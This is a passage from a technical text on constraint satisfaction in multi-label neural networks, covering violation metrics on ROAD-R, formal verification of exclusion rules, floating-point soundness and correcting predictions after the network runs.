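Developers can also look for combinations that are rare or absent in the data, as Francobaldi and Lombardi did for their experiments. But two labels may never appear together simply because both are rare. If two unrelated labels each apply to 1% of images, a dataset of 2,000 images would contain an average of 0.2 images with both, and the chance of finding none is about 82%. If each label applied to 10% of images, about 20 images should have both, and finding none would be strong evidence that the absence is not due to chance (author's arithmetic).

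Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote rules from their knowledge of road traffic and kept only those that the true labels satisfied throughout the dataset. They also left out rules about how people ought to behave, such as the rule that pedestrians should use crossings, because people break them.

A rule can pass this test and still be wrong. The ROAD-R list forbids "red" and "amber" together, but the videos come from Oxford, and British traffic lights briefly show both before turning green. The rule passed because no annotated box has both labels (author's observation).

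### When a rule contradicts the true labels

The data check removed some correct rules. For example, a vehicle cannot move towards the camera and away from it at the same time, but some annotations contain both labels by mistake. Giunchiglia and colleagues dropped this rule to keep the rule set consistent with the data and leave the original dataset unchanged.

If 2% of the true label sets break a rule, a classifier that always obeys it gets at least those 2% wrong, and a correct prediction on any of them counts as a violation. Training can also fail if the model gives forbidden label sets a probability of zero, because the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the true label set's probability, is infinite when that set is forbidden (author's inference).

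If an annotation breaks a rule because the rule has real exceptions, one should drop or narrow the rule. If the annotation is wrong, it is better to correct it, because nobody counts violations of a dropped rule. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, point out that any real driving system would need the dropped rules, and call it odd to train a model on labels known to be wrong and correct its output later. They recommend writing the rules before collecting the data. Annotation software could then reject an impossible combination as soon as someone enters it.

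### Three measures of violation

Giunchiglia and colleagues report the violation rate (the share of predictions that break at least one rule), the average number of violations per prediction, and the share of rules that at least one prediction breaks. Which model is better can depend on the measure. In a constructed example, two models label 100 X-rays. Model A breaks both exclusion rules on 10 images, and model B breaks only the rule about "no finding" and "effusion", on 15 images.

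| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 10% | 15% |
| Violations per prediction | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Share of rules ever broken | 100% | 50% |

The violation rate is the most useful measure if a single violation makes a prediction unusable. It is also the only one of the three measures that redundant rules cannot change. A prediction with "car" and "red" but no traffic light breaks at least two ROAD-R rules, so the number of violations per prediction counts one mistake more than once. The share of rules ever broken counts a rule broken once the same as a rule broken constantly, and it can't fall as the test set gets larger.

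An average over all predictions can also hide failures on rare objects. If traffic lights make up 2% of all boxes and a model labels a quarter of them both red and green, the violation rate for this pair over all boxes is only 0.5% (author's example). For a rule like this, the 25% rate among traffic lights is more informative.

### What the ROAD-R study found

The dataset has 22 videos of about eight minutes each. Annotators drew boxes around road users and traffic lights and gave each box a subset of 41 labels: 10 agents, 19 actions (including the three signal colours) and 12 locations. The rules fall into three types.

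| Type of rule | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two negated labels (exclusion pair) | 214 | A traffic light is never both red and green |
| One negated label, the rest plain | 27 | Only pedestrians and cyclists can wait to cross |
| Plain labels only | 2 | Every box has at least one agent |

The other rule with only plain labels requires a location for every agent except traffic lights. Of the 2^41 (about 2.2 trillion) possible label sets, the rules allow 4,985,868, or about one in 441,000.

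Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six network designs for video, all current at the time, within the same object detector. A model predicts a label for a box if the label's score, between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.9. They report that at every threshold, over 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, and that the rate reached 99% at 0.9. (*Machine Learning with Requirements* gives the minimum for the same models as 89%.) Most predictions broke about two rules. All six models sometimes predicted that a traffic light was both red and green.

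More accurate models can break the rules more often, as the recurrent model RCGRU did compared with the simpler C2D. *Machine Learning with Requirements* reports a similar result for models that predict a patient's risk of developing diabetes within one to ten years. The predicted risk should never fall as the period gets longer, but neural networks and the tree-based method XGBoost broke this rule for over 99% of patients. Logistic regression and random forests broke it for around 20%, and random forests had the fewest violations despite being the least accurate at five years. This rule is a set of linear inequalities rather than exclusions, so high violation rates are not specific to combinatorial properties.

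### How much of the 90% comes from exclusions

The ROAD-R figure of 90% is the share of predictions that break at least one rule, not the share that contain an impossible pair. A prediction with no labels breaks no exclusions, but it breaks the two rules that require an agent and a location. At a threshold of 1, every prediction is empty, so the violation rate is 100%, with two violations per prediction. At a threshold of 0, the models predict all 41 labels, and the rate is again 100%, but with 214 violations per prediction, all of them exclusions.

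Giunchiglia and colleagues do not break the 90% down by type of rule, but the effect of the threshold gives some indication (author's inference). Raising the threshold can only remove labels from a prediction, so for a fixed set of boxes, the share of predictions that break an exclusion cannot increase. The total violation rate still rose to 99%, so the additional violations must come from the 29 rules that contain a plain label. An empty prediction would also produce the typical count of two violations, which suggests that many boxes had no label above the threshold, although other mixtures could give the same count.

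Some of the violations were broken exclusions. At a threshold of 0.5, each of the six models labelled at least one box as both a pedestrian and a cyclist, and each also left at least one box without an agent label. The published figures do not show what share of the total each type of violation accounts for, and the shares could differ a lot between thresholds.

Part of the problem is how the models produce labels. The 214 exclusions include all 45 pairs of agents, so together with the "at least one agent" rule they require exactly one agent per box. As shown earlier, a network with continuous scores and a separate threshold for each label can satisfy "exactly one" on a connected input domain only by giving the same answer for every input. More training data would not remove this obstacle, but the obstacle doesn't explain a violation rate as high as 90%.

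### The repaired models

Giunchiglia and colleagues then tried two repairs. One adds a penalty for broken rules to the training objective, and the other replaces each forbidden prediction with an allowed one after the network has run. They measured accuracy by frame mean average precision (f-mAP), which is averaged over all labels and is higher when a model gives correct boxes higher scores than incorrect ones. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps enough with the true box. An overlap of 0.5 means the area the two boxes share is half the area they cover together.

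The table gives f-mAP at this overlap, in percent. It shows the Łukasiewicz penalty, one of three tested. The weighted correction discourages changes to labels on which the model is accurate and confident.

| Model | Original | Penalty only | Correction with fewest changes | Weighted correction | Penalty and weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.69 | 27.86 |
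| I3D | 30.12 | 31.03 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 31.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 31.63 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 31.65 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 31.02 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.47 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.56 |

The best model, RCGRU with both repairs, rose from 30.78 to 31.81 at an overlap of 0.5, and from 15.98 to 17.27 at the stricter overlap of 0.75. The penalty accounts for 1.00 of the 1.03 points gained at 0.5, but no penalty significantly reduced the number of predictions with violations. The correction removed all violations and added the remaining 0.03 points.

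Changing as few labels as possible lowered the accuracy of every model, by 0.26 points on average. The weighted correction never lowered it and added 0.07 points on average (author's arithmetic). These differences are small, and for each entry Giunchiglia and colleagues chose the penalty weight or threshold that gave the best score, which tends to overstate the repaired models' accuracy. It is safer to conclude that full compliance hardly reduced accuracy.

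Later work on the same data points the same way. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, tested penalties on RCGRU with different amounts of labelled data. With all labels, the Łukasiewicz penalty raised f-mAP from 33.39 to 34.42, while another penalty lowered it to 32.16. With only 20% of the labels, the best penalty raised it from 26.81 to 30.76, so the rules helped most when data were scarce. (These scores come from the validation videos.)

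In their 2026 benchmark, Bortolotti and colleagues divided ROAD-R into about 47,000 short clips and trained a model on roughly 80% of them. The model's output layer gives every forbidden label set a probability of zero, so the model cannot break the reference rules, but its F1 score was only 0.31. This score is not comparable with f-mAP, but it shows that a model can follow every rule and still get most labels wrong.

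### How small violation rates add up

A model can break each exclusion rarely and still produce many forbidden predictions, because there are so many pairs. If each of 214 pairs fails with probability p, independently of the others, the violation rate is

1 − (1 − p)^214.

The calculation assumes that pairs fail independently. Without that assumption, the rate can be as low as p, if all pairs fail on the same predictions, or as high as 214p (at most 100%), if no two pairs fail together (author's arithmetic).

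| Rate per pair | Violation rate if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Violations per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.1% | 0.01% | 2.1% | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 19% | 0.1% | 21% | 0.21 |
| 1% | 88% | 1% | 100% | 2.14 |

The last column does not assume that failures are independent, because averages add either way. In practice, failures tend to cluster because pairs share labels. If a model wrongly adds "no finding" to an X-ray with effusion and a fracture, it breaks both exclusion rules at once. For a given failure rate per pair, clustering lowers the violation rate, so the figure that assumes independence is often too high.

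If the pairs failed independently, each could fail only about once in 21,000 predictions for the total to stay below 1%. A developer who checks the pairs one by one may therefore find every rate acceptable even though the total is too high. The diabetes models show the same effect on a smaller scale. If their nine year-to-year steps failed independently, a failure rate of about 2.5% per step would produce violations for 20% of patients. Producing violations for 99% of patients would take a failure rate of about 40% per step, so compounding alone does not explain the worst models.

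### What a test without violations shows

Suppose that a model breaks no rule on n test inputs. If its true violation rate is p and the inputs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a test without violations would happen less than 5% of the time, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper limit. After 1,000 clean predictions, the limit is 0.3%. With a single violation among the n predictions, it rises to about 4.7/n.

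The limit applies to all rules together if the test checks all of them. For example, 300 predictions without a violation are enough to put the total violation rate below 1%, whether there are two exclusion pairs or 214. Showing that fewer than one prediction in a million breaks a rule takes about three million independent inputs without a violation.

Neighbouring video frames show nearly the same scene, so video is a poor source of independent inputs. If a model produced no violations on 47,000 ROAD-R clips, treating the clips as independent would give an upper limit of 0.006% on the violation rate. But the clips come from only 22 videos. If each video counts as one observation, the same result shows only that fewer than about 13% of similar videos would contain a violation (author's arithmetic). The realistic limit lies between these figures and depends on how much the frames within a video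 vary.

Even with independent inputs, the limit applies only when the model is used on the same mix of inputs that the test was drawn from. Suppose a model breaks a rule on every image of a rare kind that makes up one in 100,000 images. A test with 10,000 images would contain none of them about 90% of the time. If the model is later used in a city where such images are common, the limit no longer applies. It also doesn't apply when someone searches for a failure, because that person needs to find only one.

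A model can also fail on an input very similar to one it handles well. In an example from *Machine Learning with Requirements*, the video model I3D labelled a traffic light as red, and one frame later labelled the same light as both red and green. A test that included only the first frame would not have revealed the error.

### Why recall matters

Making a model worse can easily lower its violation rate. A classifier that never predicts any labels satisfies every exclusion pair, and raising the threshold moves any classifier in that direction. Recall, the share of true labels that the model predicts, reveals this because it is zero when the model predicts nothing. Precision, the share of predicted labels that are true, doesn't reveal it, since a model that predicts only a few very safe labels can have high precision.

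Rules that require a label exclude the empty prediction but still allow other useless ones. A model that labels every box in ROAD-R "traffic light", with no colour, action or location, satisfies all 243 rules (author's check). Its recall is zero for each of the other 40 labels, but its average recall over all boxes would be higher in a street with many traffic lights. Recall should therefore also be reported for each label, especially rare ones.

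The same applies to repairs. When a model predicts "no finding", "effusion" and "fracture" for an X-ray, removing all three labels brings the violation rate to zero, and so does removing only "no finding". But if the patient has effusion and a fracture, the first repair has a recall of 0% and the second has a recall of 100%.

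## Proving that no input breaks the rules

Even a long test that finds no violations leaves most inputs unchecked. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a property and searches for a proof that the property holds for every input in the domain. It returns a proof, a counterexample or, if it runs out of time, no answer. A verifier is sound if it proves only true properties, and complete if it can prove every true property.

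### From a rule to a search

Take the rule that "no finding" (u) never appears with "effusion" (v). Verification has four steps:

1. Fix the input domain D. This can be a small box around one X-ray, in which each pixel may change by at most ε, or the set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Negate the property. The rule fails if some x in D has z_u(x) ≥ 0 and z_v(x) ≥ 0.
3. Search D for such an x.
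4. If the search finds one, run the network on it to confirm that it predicts both labels. If the search rules out every x in D, the rule holds throughout D.

The unsafe scores form a single quadrant, which is convex and so a simpler shape than the L formed by the allowed scores. The unsafe region is convex for every clause, because a prediction breaks a clause only when all its literals are false. Checking the 243 clauses of ROAD-R therefore takes 243 searches, each for a point in one convex region of score space (author's derivation).

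With several exclusion pairs, the unsafe set is the union of their quadrants, so a verifier can check each pair with a separate query. The rules hold if no query finds an input that breaks them. The table shows the total time needed to run the queries one after another (author's arithmetic).

| Exclusion pairs | Queries | At 1 second each | At 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ROAD-R list | 214 | 3.6 minutes | 36 hours |
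| All pairs of 41 labels | 820 | 14 minutes | 5.7 days |
| All pairs of 1,000 labels | 499,500 | 5.8 days | 9.5 years |

A verifier can skip many queries on a small domain. If an upper bound on a label's score is below 0, the network never predicts that label there, and every pair containing it is safe. The verifier can bound all 1,000 scores first. If only five can reach 0, ten pairs remain to check.

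For ReLU networks, checking that two labels u and v are never predicted together is in the same worst-case complexity class as checking a bound on a single output, because each problem can be translated into the other (author's derivation). The network predicts both labels exactly when the smaller of their scores is at least 0. A ReLU unit can compute that smaller score, because min(a, b) = a − max(a − b, 0), so the exclusion query becomes a bound on one output of a slightly larger network. Conversely, if v has a constant score of 1, it is always predicted, so excluding the pair means never predicting u.

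### Why separate bounds fail

Suppose the two scores depend on a quantity z between −1 and 1:

z_u = z − 0.2 and z_v = −z − 0.2.

Each score can reach 0.8, one at z = 1 and the other at z = −1. A verifier that uses only these two limits cannot rule out the point (0.8, 0.8), where the network would predict both labels. But the scores always add up to −0.4, so they can't both be at least 0. The square defined by the separate bounds therefore includes points where both labels are predicted, even though the actual outputs lie on a line segment that contains no such points.

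The same problem arises inside networks. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built networks with pairs of ReLU units whose inputs are w·x + b₁ and −w·x + b₂. The inputs in each pair always add up to b₁ + b₂ = 2γ, a positive number, so the larger one is at least γ. This is enough to prove that the classifier's answer never changes. A verifier that treats the units separately also has to consider the impossible case in which both output zero.

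### A joint certificate

One can prove an exclusion with a weighted average of the two scores. Choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 and show that

λ·z_u(x) + (1 − λ)·z_v(x) < 0 for every x in D.

With λ = 1/2, this is the earlier condition z_u + z_v < 0, and other weights prove the exclusion for the same reason. The inequality is an ordinary upper bound on one new output. In the example, the average is (2λ − 1)·z − 0.2. Its maximum, |2λ − 1| − 0.2, is negative for any λ strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, so any weight in that range gives a proof. Weights of 0 and 1 bound only one score, and both fail.

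If the scores are affine (linear plus a constant) and D is convex, closed and bounded, a suitable weight exists whenever the rule holds (author's derivation):

1. The pairs of scores that the network can produce on D form a convex, closed and bounded set.
2. If the rule holds, this set doesn't meet the forbidden quadrant. As with the convex conditions on scores described earlier, a straight line with non-negative weights a and b then separates the two.
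3. Because the set is closed and bounded, one can choose the line so that every output satisfies a·z_u + b·z_v < 0. Dividing by a + b gives λ.

For a ReLU network, one weight may not be enough. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

z_u = 4·max(x, 0) − 1 and z_v = 4·max(−x, 0) − 1.

At least one of the two ReLU terms is always zero, so at least one score is always −1 and the rule holds. The scores are (3, −1) at x = 1 and (−1, 3) at x = −1. The weighted average is negative at the first point only if λ < 1/4 and at the second only if λ > 3/4, so no single λ works for the whole interval. Splitting the interval at 0 solves the problem, because λ = 0 works for x ≥ 0, where the second score is always −1, and λ = 1 works for x ≤ 0, where the first score is always −1.

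The same idea gives a complete method for any ReLU network on a box. Fixing each unit as active or inactive divides the box into convex pieces on which the scores are affine. If the rule holds on a piece, a single weight suffices for that piece. But a network with n units can have up to 2^n pieces, so a practical verifier has to find proofs that cover many pieces at once.

### How the main kinds of verifier handle the query

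**Mixed-integer programming** describes the network by linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU unit has input s and output h, and s is known to lie between L < 0 and U > 0. With a variable a that is 0 or 1, the constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ U·a, h ≤ s − L·(1 − a)

force h = s when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. A unit whose input can't change sign needs no such variable. To check an exclusion pair, the solver maximises a number t subject to t ≤ z_u and t ≤ z_v, and the rule holds if the maximum is negative. The exclusion itself adds no yes-or-no variables to the query, because they all come from the network (author's derivation).

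**Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT)** combines a search over yes-or-no choices with an arithmetic solver. The search fixes some ReLU units as active or inactive, and the solver checks whether any input is consistent with these choices and with z_u ≥ 0 and z_v ≥ 0. If the solver finds a contradiction, the search can record which choices caused it and avoid that combination later. Both methods are exact in principle, but they scale poorly to large, deep networks.

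Verification tools can work well on small networks. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani et al., 2025) applies the SMT-based tool Marabou to two networks that detect faults in satellite reaction wheels. Each network has one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units, so it has at most 1,024 combinations of active and inactive units. At this size, Marabou always reaches a definite answer.

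**Bound propagation with branching** calculates limits on each layer's values from the limits on the previous layer. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each unit. More precise versions bound each unit by linear functions of the input, so that opposite dependencies can cancel. If the limits are too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the domain, or splits on whether a ReLU unit is active or inactive, and tries again on each part.

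For an exclusion pair, averaging the two scores before bounding them can give a tighter limit. In the example with z − 0.2 and −z − 0.2, bounding each score first and then averaging gives an upper limit of 0.8, which is too high to prove the exclusion. Averaging the two output formulas first, with λ = 1/2, cancels z and gives a limit of −0.2. A tool of this kind can therefore check an exclusion by adding the weighted average as a new output and bounding that (author's derivation).

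Some tools instead calculate a set that contains every possible output of the network, and could compare it with all the forbidden quadrants at once. But if that set is convex and the network can produce (3, −1) and (−1, 3), the set also contains (1, 1), which is in a forbidden quadrant. These tools therefore need to split the domain as well.

Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers on 225 cases whose construction guaranteed that the correct answer was "robust". Fourteen cases used the paired ReLU units described above. Each case had a 600-second time limit, and the average times include cases that reached it.

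| Verifier | Paired-unit cases proved (of 14) | Average time | All cases proved (of 225) | False claims of a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (bounds and branching) | 13 | 70 s | 193 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 21 s | 160 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT (SMT-style search) | 6 | 510 s | 188 | 2 |
| Marabou (SMT) | 2 | 508 s | 122 | 5 |
| nnenum (output sets) | 0 (unsupported) | – | 102 | 1 |

The paired units are only a proxy for exclusion pairs, since they are inside the network and satisfy "at least one" rather than "not both". The tests also ran without a graphics card, which α,β-CROWN can use to speed up. Still, the gap between 14 proofs and two on the same cases suggests that the choice of tool matters a lot when two quantities are linked.

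### How tools handle "or"

Most verifiers read properties in a format called VNN-LIB, and a file in this format describes the counterexamples to look for. For the X-ray rules, the condition on the outputs is

(z_no finding ≥ 0 and z_effusion ≥ 0) or (z_no finding ≥ 0 and z_fracture ≥ 0).

This fits the rules of the annual competition for verifiers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that the competition's properties consist of alternatives joined by "or", each a list of conditions joined by "and". Robustness has the same form, since a counterexample is an input for which any one of the other classes scores higher than the expected class.

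The format allows more general conditions than most tools handle well. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025) report in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* that most verifiers are optimised for output conditions that use only "and" or only "or". They convert the condition into a few extra ReLU layers, so that the verifier has to bound only one output. They tested this on 8,870 cases, with networks of up to 138 million parameters, and it outperformed earlier encodings designed for particular properties.

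For exclusion pairs, one can either run 214 queries that use only "and", or add layers that compute the smaller score in each pair and then the largest of these 214 values. The second approach needs only one query, but its extra ReLU units may add to the branching.

Separate queries also avoid a type of bug that Troxell and colleagues found in a verifier they do not name. When a property had several alternatives, one of the verifier's routines returned only the result for the last one. If a network could break the rule about effusion but not the one about fracture, and fracture came last, such a tool could report that both rules hold. A verifier should report a counterexample if any alternative is possible, and a proof only if all are impossible. The developers have fixed the bug.

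The format has also improved. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticised it for allowing a property to refer to only one network. That restriction affects rules that compare two inputs, but not exclusion pairs. The new version, described in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), allows several networks and several runs, and has a formal grammar and a precise meaning. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track had a version in the new format, though tools fell back on the old one when they encountered constructs they didn't recognise.

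Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part that year, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. The ranking is based on total scores across many kinds of property, so it does not show which tools are best on exclusion pairs. The scoring encourages caution, because a tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

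### A single bound can also be hard

The output condition is often not the main source of difficulty. *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds* (Soletskyi and Dalrymple, 2024) studies a network with one output f and the simplest kind of rule, f(x) ≤ 0. The rule must hold at every point of a d-dimensional ball, not just for small changes to known inputs. The data come from two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. If the rule holds throughout the inner ball, the network classifies every point on the inner sphere correctly.

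Their bound uses semidefinite programming (SDP), a type of convex optimisation over matrices. A ReLU unit with input s and output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s and h·(h − s) = 0.

The last condition contains products of variables, so the method works with a matrix of all products of inputs and unit outputs, in which the condition is linear. A matrix from a real run of the network has rank one, which is hard to enforce. The relaxation requires only that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which gives an upper bound on f that a solver can compute in polynomial time. Because the matrix contains products of different units' outputs, it retains information about how they vary together.

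Soletskyi and Dalrymple prove that for large random networks, the semidefinite programming (SDP) bound on a ball of fixed radius stays below a constant as the dimension d grows. Two common methods based on linear bounds give bounds that grow at least in proportion to d, even with a single hidden layer. Branching, which splits the problem into parts, can tighten these bounds, but the number of parts needed grows exponentially with d.

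They then trained networks to satisfy the SDP bound and measured how long it took to verify them.

| Input dimension | Hidden units | SDP | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 8 | 48 | 3 s | 106 s |
| 9 | 54 | 2.4 s | 508 s |
| 10 | 60 | 2.4 s | 7,484 s |
| 20 | 120 | 10.4 s | none reported |
| 40 | 240 | 163 s | none reported |

The comparison favours SDP because the training optimised the SDP bound. But an exact tool that wins competitions needed over two hours to compute one bound on a network with 10 inputs and 60 hidden units. The SDP method also has limits. At d = 40, the network's accuracy was only 92%, and when a cube replaced the ball, accuracy fell quickly as the dimension grew.

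An exclusion query over a large domain has the same difficulty. One could apply the SDP bound to the weighted average λ·z_u + (1 − λ)·z_v, which is also a single output (author's suggestion). Soletskyi and Dalrymple did not test several labels.

### Networks joined to probabilistic reasoning

Some systems calculate how probable it is that the rules hold, given the network's probability for each label. In the X-ray example, this is

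P = (1 − p_no finding) + p_no finding · (1 − p_effusion) · (1 − p_fracture).

In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), the task is to find the lowest and highest values that such a probability can take when the input changes slightly. Suppose a verifier has already bounded each of n label probabilities. P is linear in each of them when the others stay fixed, so its extremes occur where every label probability is at one of its two limits. In the worst case, the verifier must check all 2^n combinations of limits, and calculating P for even one of them is #P-hard.

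Manginas and colleagues show that the combined problem is NP^#P-hard, which roughly means it remains hard even for a search that can instantly answer any counting problem at each step. Compiling the rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications moves the counting into a single preparatory step, but finding the exact limits for each input is still NP-hard.

Their relaxation attaches the circuit to the network as extra layers and passes intervals through both. The resulting bounds are sound but can be loose. Suppose p_no finding lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and the other two probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.3. The true range of P is 0.796 to 0.962, but interval arithmetic gives 0.698 to 1.124 because it treats the two occurrences of p_no finding as if they could vary independently (author's calculation).

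They measured how much this looseness weakens verification in a task of adding handwritten digits, where each additional digit makes the circuit larger. They compared the relaxation with a hybrid method that uses intervals for the network and an exact solver for the circuit. The table gives the share of cases proved robust when each pixel may change by up to 0.001.

| Digits | Exact solver for the circuit | Intervals throughout |
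|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.17% | 86.11% |
| 4 | 81.33% | 81.21% |
| 5 | 78.31% | 76.67% |

The relaxation lost little precision and scaled much better, finishing every experiment within the 72-hour limit. The hybrid method completed fewer than 5% of the six-digit cases at this pixel change, and none of the five- or six-digit cases at a pixel change of 0.01. Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image to verify the digit classifier alone.

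They also used ROAD-R images to test two driving rules: a red light or a car in front requires braking, and the vehicle must brake or accelerate but not both. One network detects the light and the car, and the other chooses the action. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per image, even though each image has 230,400 input values. The share of images proved robust was 97% for pixel changes of up to 0.00001, 83% for 0.0001, 6% for 0.0005 and zero for 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The intervals may be too loose to prove compliance at this level, so the zero doesn't show that the networks break the rules.

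Such a proof is also weaker than a proof that the predicted labels obey the rules. Manginas and colleagues count an image as robust if P stays above 0.5. Suppose the networks give a red light a probability of 0.6, a car in front a probability of 0, and acceleration a probability of 0.6. P is then 0.64, so the image counts as robust even though the predicted labels, "red light" and "accelerate", break the rules.

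A threshold of 0.75 on P would be enough for exclusion pairs (author's derivation). If a network predicts both labels of a pair, each has a probability of at least 0.5. If the labels are treated as independent, the probability that both apply is at least 0.25, so P is at most 0.75. A proof that P always exceeds 0.75 thus rules out every forbidden pair, however many there are. The condition is not necessary, because many small probabilities can push P below 0.75 even when the network predicts no forbidden pair.

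### What a proof covers

Most verification work is local, meaning that it only considers small changes to a known input. Even many local proofs together cover too little of the domain to prove that a rule holds for every input. If a network has 100 inputs between 0 and 1, a box that lets each of them vary by 0.01 in either direction fills about 10^−170 of the domain, and a billion such boxes would still cover almost none of it (author's arithmetic).

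Exclusion rules suit global verification better than robustness does, because they need no reference input and make sense on any domain. But a large domain of images consists almost entirely of noise, and a counterexample there may look nothing like an X-ray. A developer then has to either treat the failure as irrelevant or describe realistic inputs precisely enough for a verifier to use.

The proof also covers only the part of the system that the verifier analyses. In the satellite study, the networks receive histograms that another program calculates from sensor data. Longuet and colleagues could not verify the whole pipeline, because nobody had designed it with verification in mind.

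Even a proof about the network alone usually concerns exact real arithmetic, while computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that the computed result can depend on the precision and on the order of the operations. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 1 in exact arithmetic, but it equals 0 in single precision, because the format cannot represent 2^24 + 1.

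This is enough to break an exclusion rule. Let z_u always be 1, and let

z_v = 0.5 − (2^24 + 1 − 2^24).

In exact arithmetic, z_v is −0.5 and the network never predicts v. When z_v is computed in single precision from left to right, it is 0.5 and the network predicts both labels for every input (author's construction).

Szász and colleagues used effects like this to build networks with hidden behaviour that appears only on particular hardware or software, and none of the verifiers they tested detected it. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the mismatch is between the exact model and the program that runs. Their examples are deliberate attacks, and rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually much smaller.

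A safety margin can extend a proof about exact arithmetic to the deployed network if the rounding error has a known bound. Suppose each computed score differs from its exact value by at most δ. If both computed scores are at least 0, both exact scores are at least −δ, and so is any weighted average of them. Proving that such an average stays below −δ therefore guarantees the exclusion for the deployed network (author's derivation). δ must hold for every order of operations the hardware might use. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding error is easier to bound.

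Rounding also affects counterexamples. In earlier competitions, a counterexample could count as valid even if it met the conditions only approximately, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran each proposed counterexample through a fixed reference program. If the input was valid but the output missed the conditions by up to 0.0001, the tool that proposed it still received full points, but the result no longer counted against a tool that had proved the property. For an exclusion pair, such an input has one score just below 0, so whether the network predicts both labels can depend on the machine that runs it.

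## Correcting predictions after the network has run

A verifier can find an input on which a network breaks a rule, but it does not repair the network. Output correction leaves the network unchanged and adds a step that replaces each forbidden prediction with an allowed one.

This step needs only the network's scores for the current input and, if a rule has a condition Q, the input itself. It works for networks of any size and on inputs unlike the training data. Because it uses the scores the computer actually produced, the rounding errors that can undermine a proof cannot make the corrected labels break a rule (author's inference). But the system has to solve a new problem for every input, and the rules usually allow several solutions.

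### The most probable allowed set

One option is to choose the most probable allowed set. Francobaldi and Lombardi call this maximum a posteriori (MAP) and use it as a baseline for their training method.

If the labels are statistically independent and exclusion pairs are the only rules, finding the most probable valid label set means finding the independent set (a set with no excluded pair) that has the largest sum of logits. As shown earlier, this problem is NP-hard. The logits are added because including label k in a set multiplies the set's probability by p_k / (1 − p_k), which equals e^(z_k) for a sigmoid output (author's derivation).

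### One prediction, four corrections

In the X-ray example, the logits are 2.0 for "no finding" and 1.3 each for "effusion" and "fracture", and the raw prediction contains all three labels. A correction has to remove either "no finding" or both findings. Four reasonable methods split evenly (author's calculations):

1. **Greedy choice** goes through the labels from the highest score to the lowest and keeps each one that does not conflict with a label it has already kept. It keeps "no finding" and drops the other two.
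2. **The most probable allowed set** contains both findings, because their logits add up to 2.6, against 2.0 for "no finding". This makes it e^0.6, or about 1.8, times as probable.
3. **The smallest squared change** moves the scores to the nearest allowed point in the ordinary geometric sense. Lowering "no finding" to just below 0 costs 2.0² = 4.00, while lowering both findings costs 1.3² + 1.3² = 3.38. This method keeps "no finding".
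4. **Projection onto the convex shortcut** finds the nearest scores for which "no finding" and each of the findings add up to at most 0. Because the findings have equal scores, the solution has the form (t, −t, −t). Minimising (t − 2)² + 2(t + 1.3)² gives t = −0.2. The new scores are −0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so both findings stay.

Francobaldi and Lombardi describe MAP correction as projecting a prediction onto the closest allowed point. Which point is closest depends on how closeness is measured, so the table compares the two possible repairs under five measures.

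| Measure of change | Remove "no finding" | Remove both findings | Cheaper repair keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels changed | 1 | 2 | both findings |
| Sum of changes in logits | 2.0 | 2.6 | both findings |
| Sum of squared changes in logits | 4.00 | 3.38 | "no finding" |
| Sum of changes in probabilities | 0.38 | 0.57 | both findings |
| Sum of squared changes in probabilities | 0.145 | 0.163 | both findings |

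For exclusion pairs, minimizing the sum of changes in logits always gives the most probable allowed set. Removing a label requires a change equal to its logit, so the smallest total change keeps the labels whose logits have the largest sum. Minimizing the sum of squared changes penalizes one large change more than several small ones with the same total, which favours keeping a single confident label over several weaker ones.

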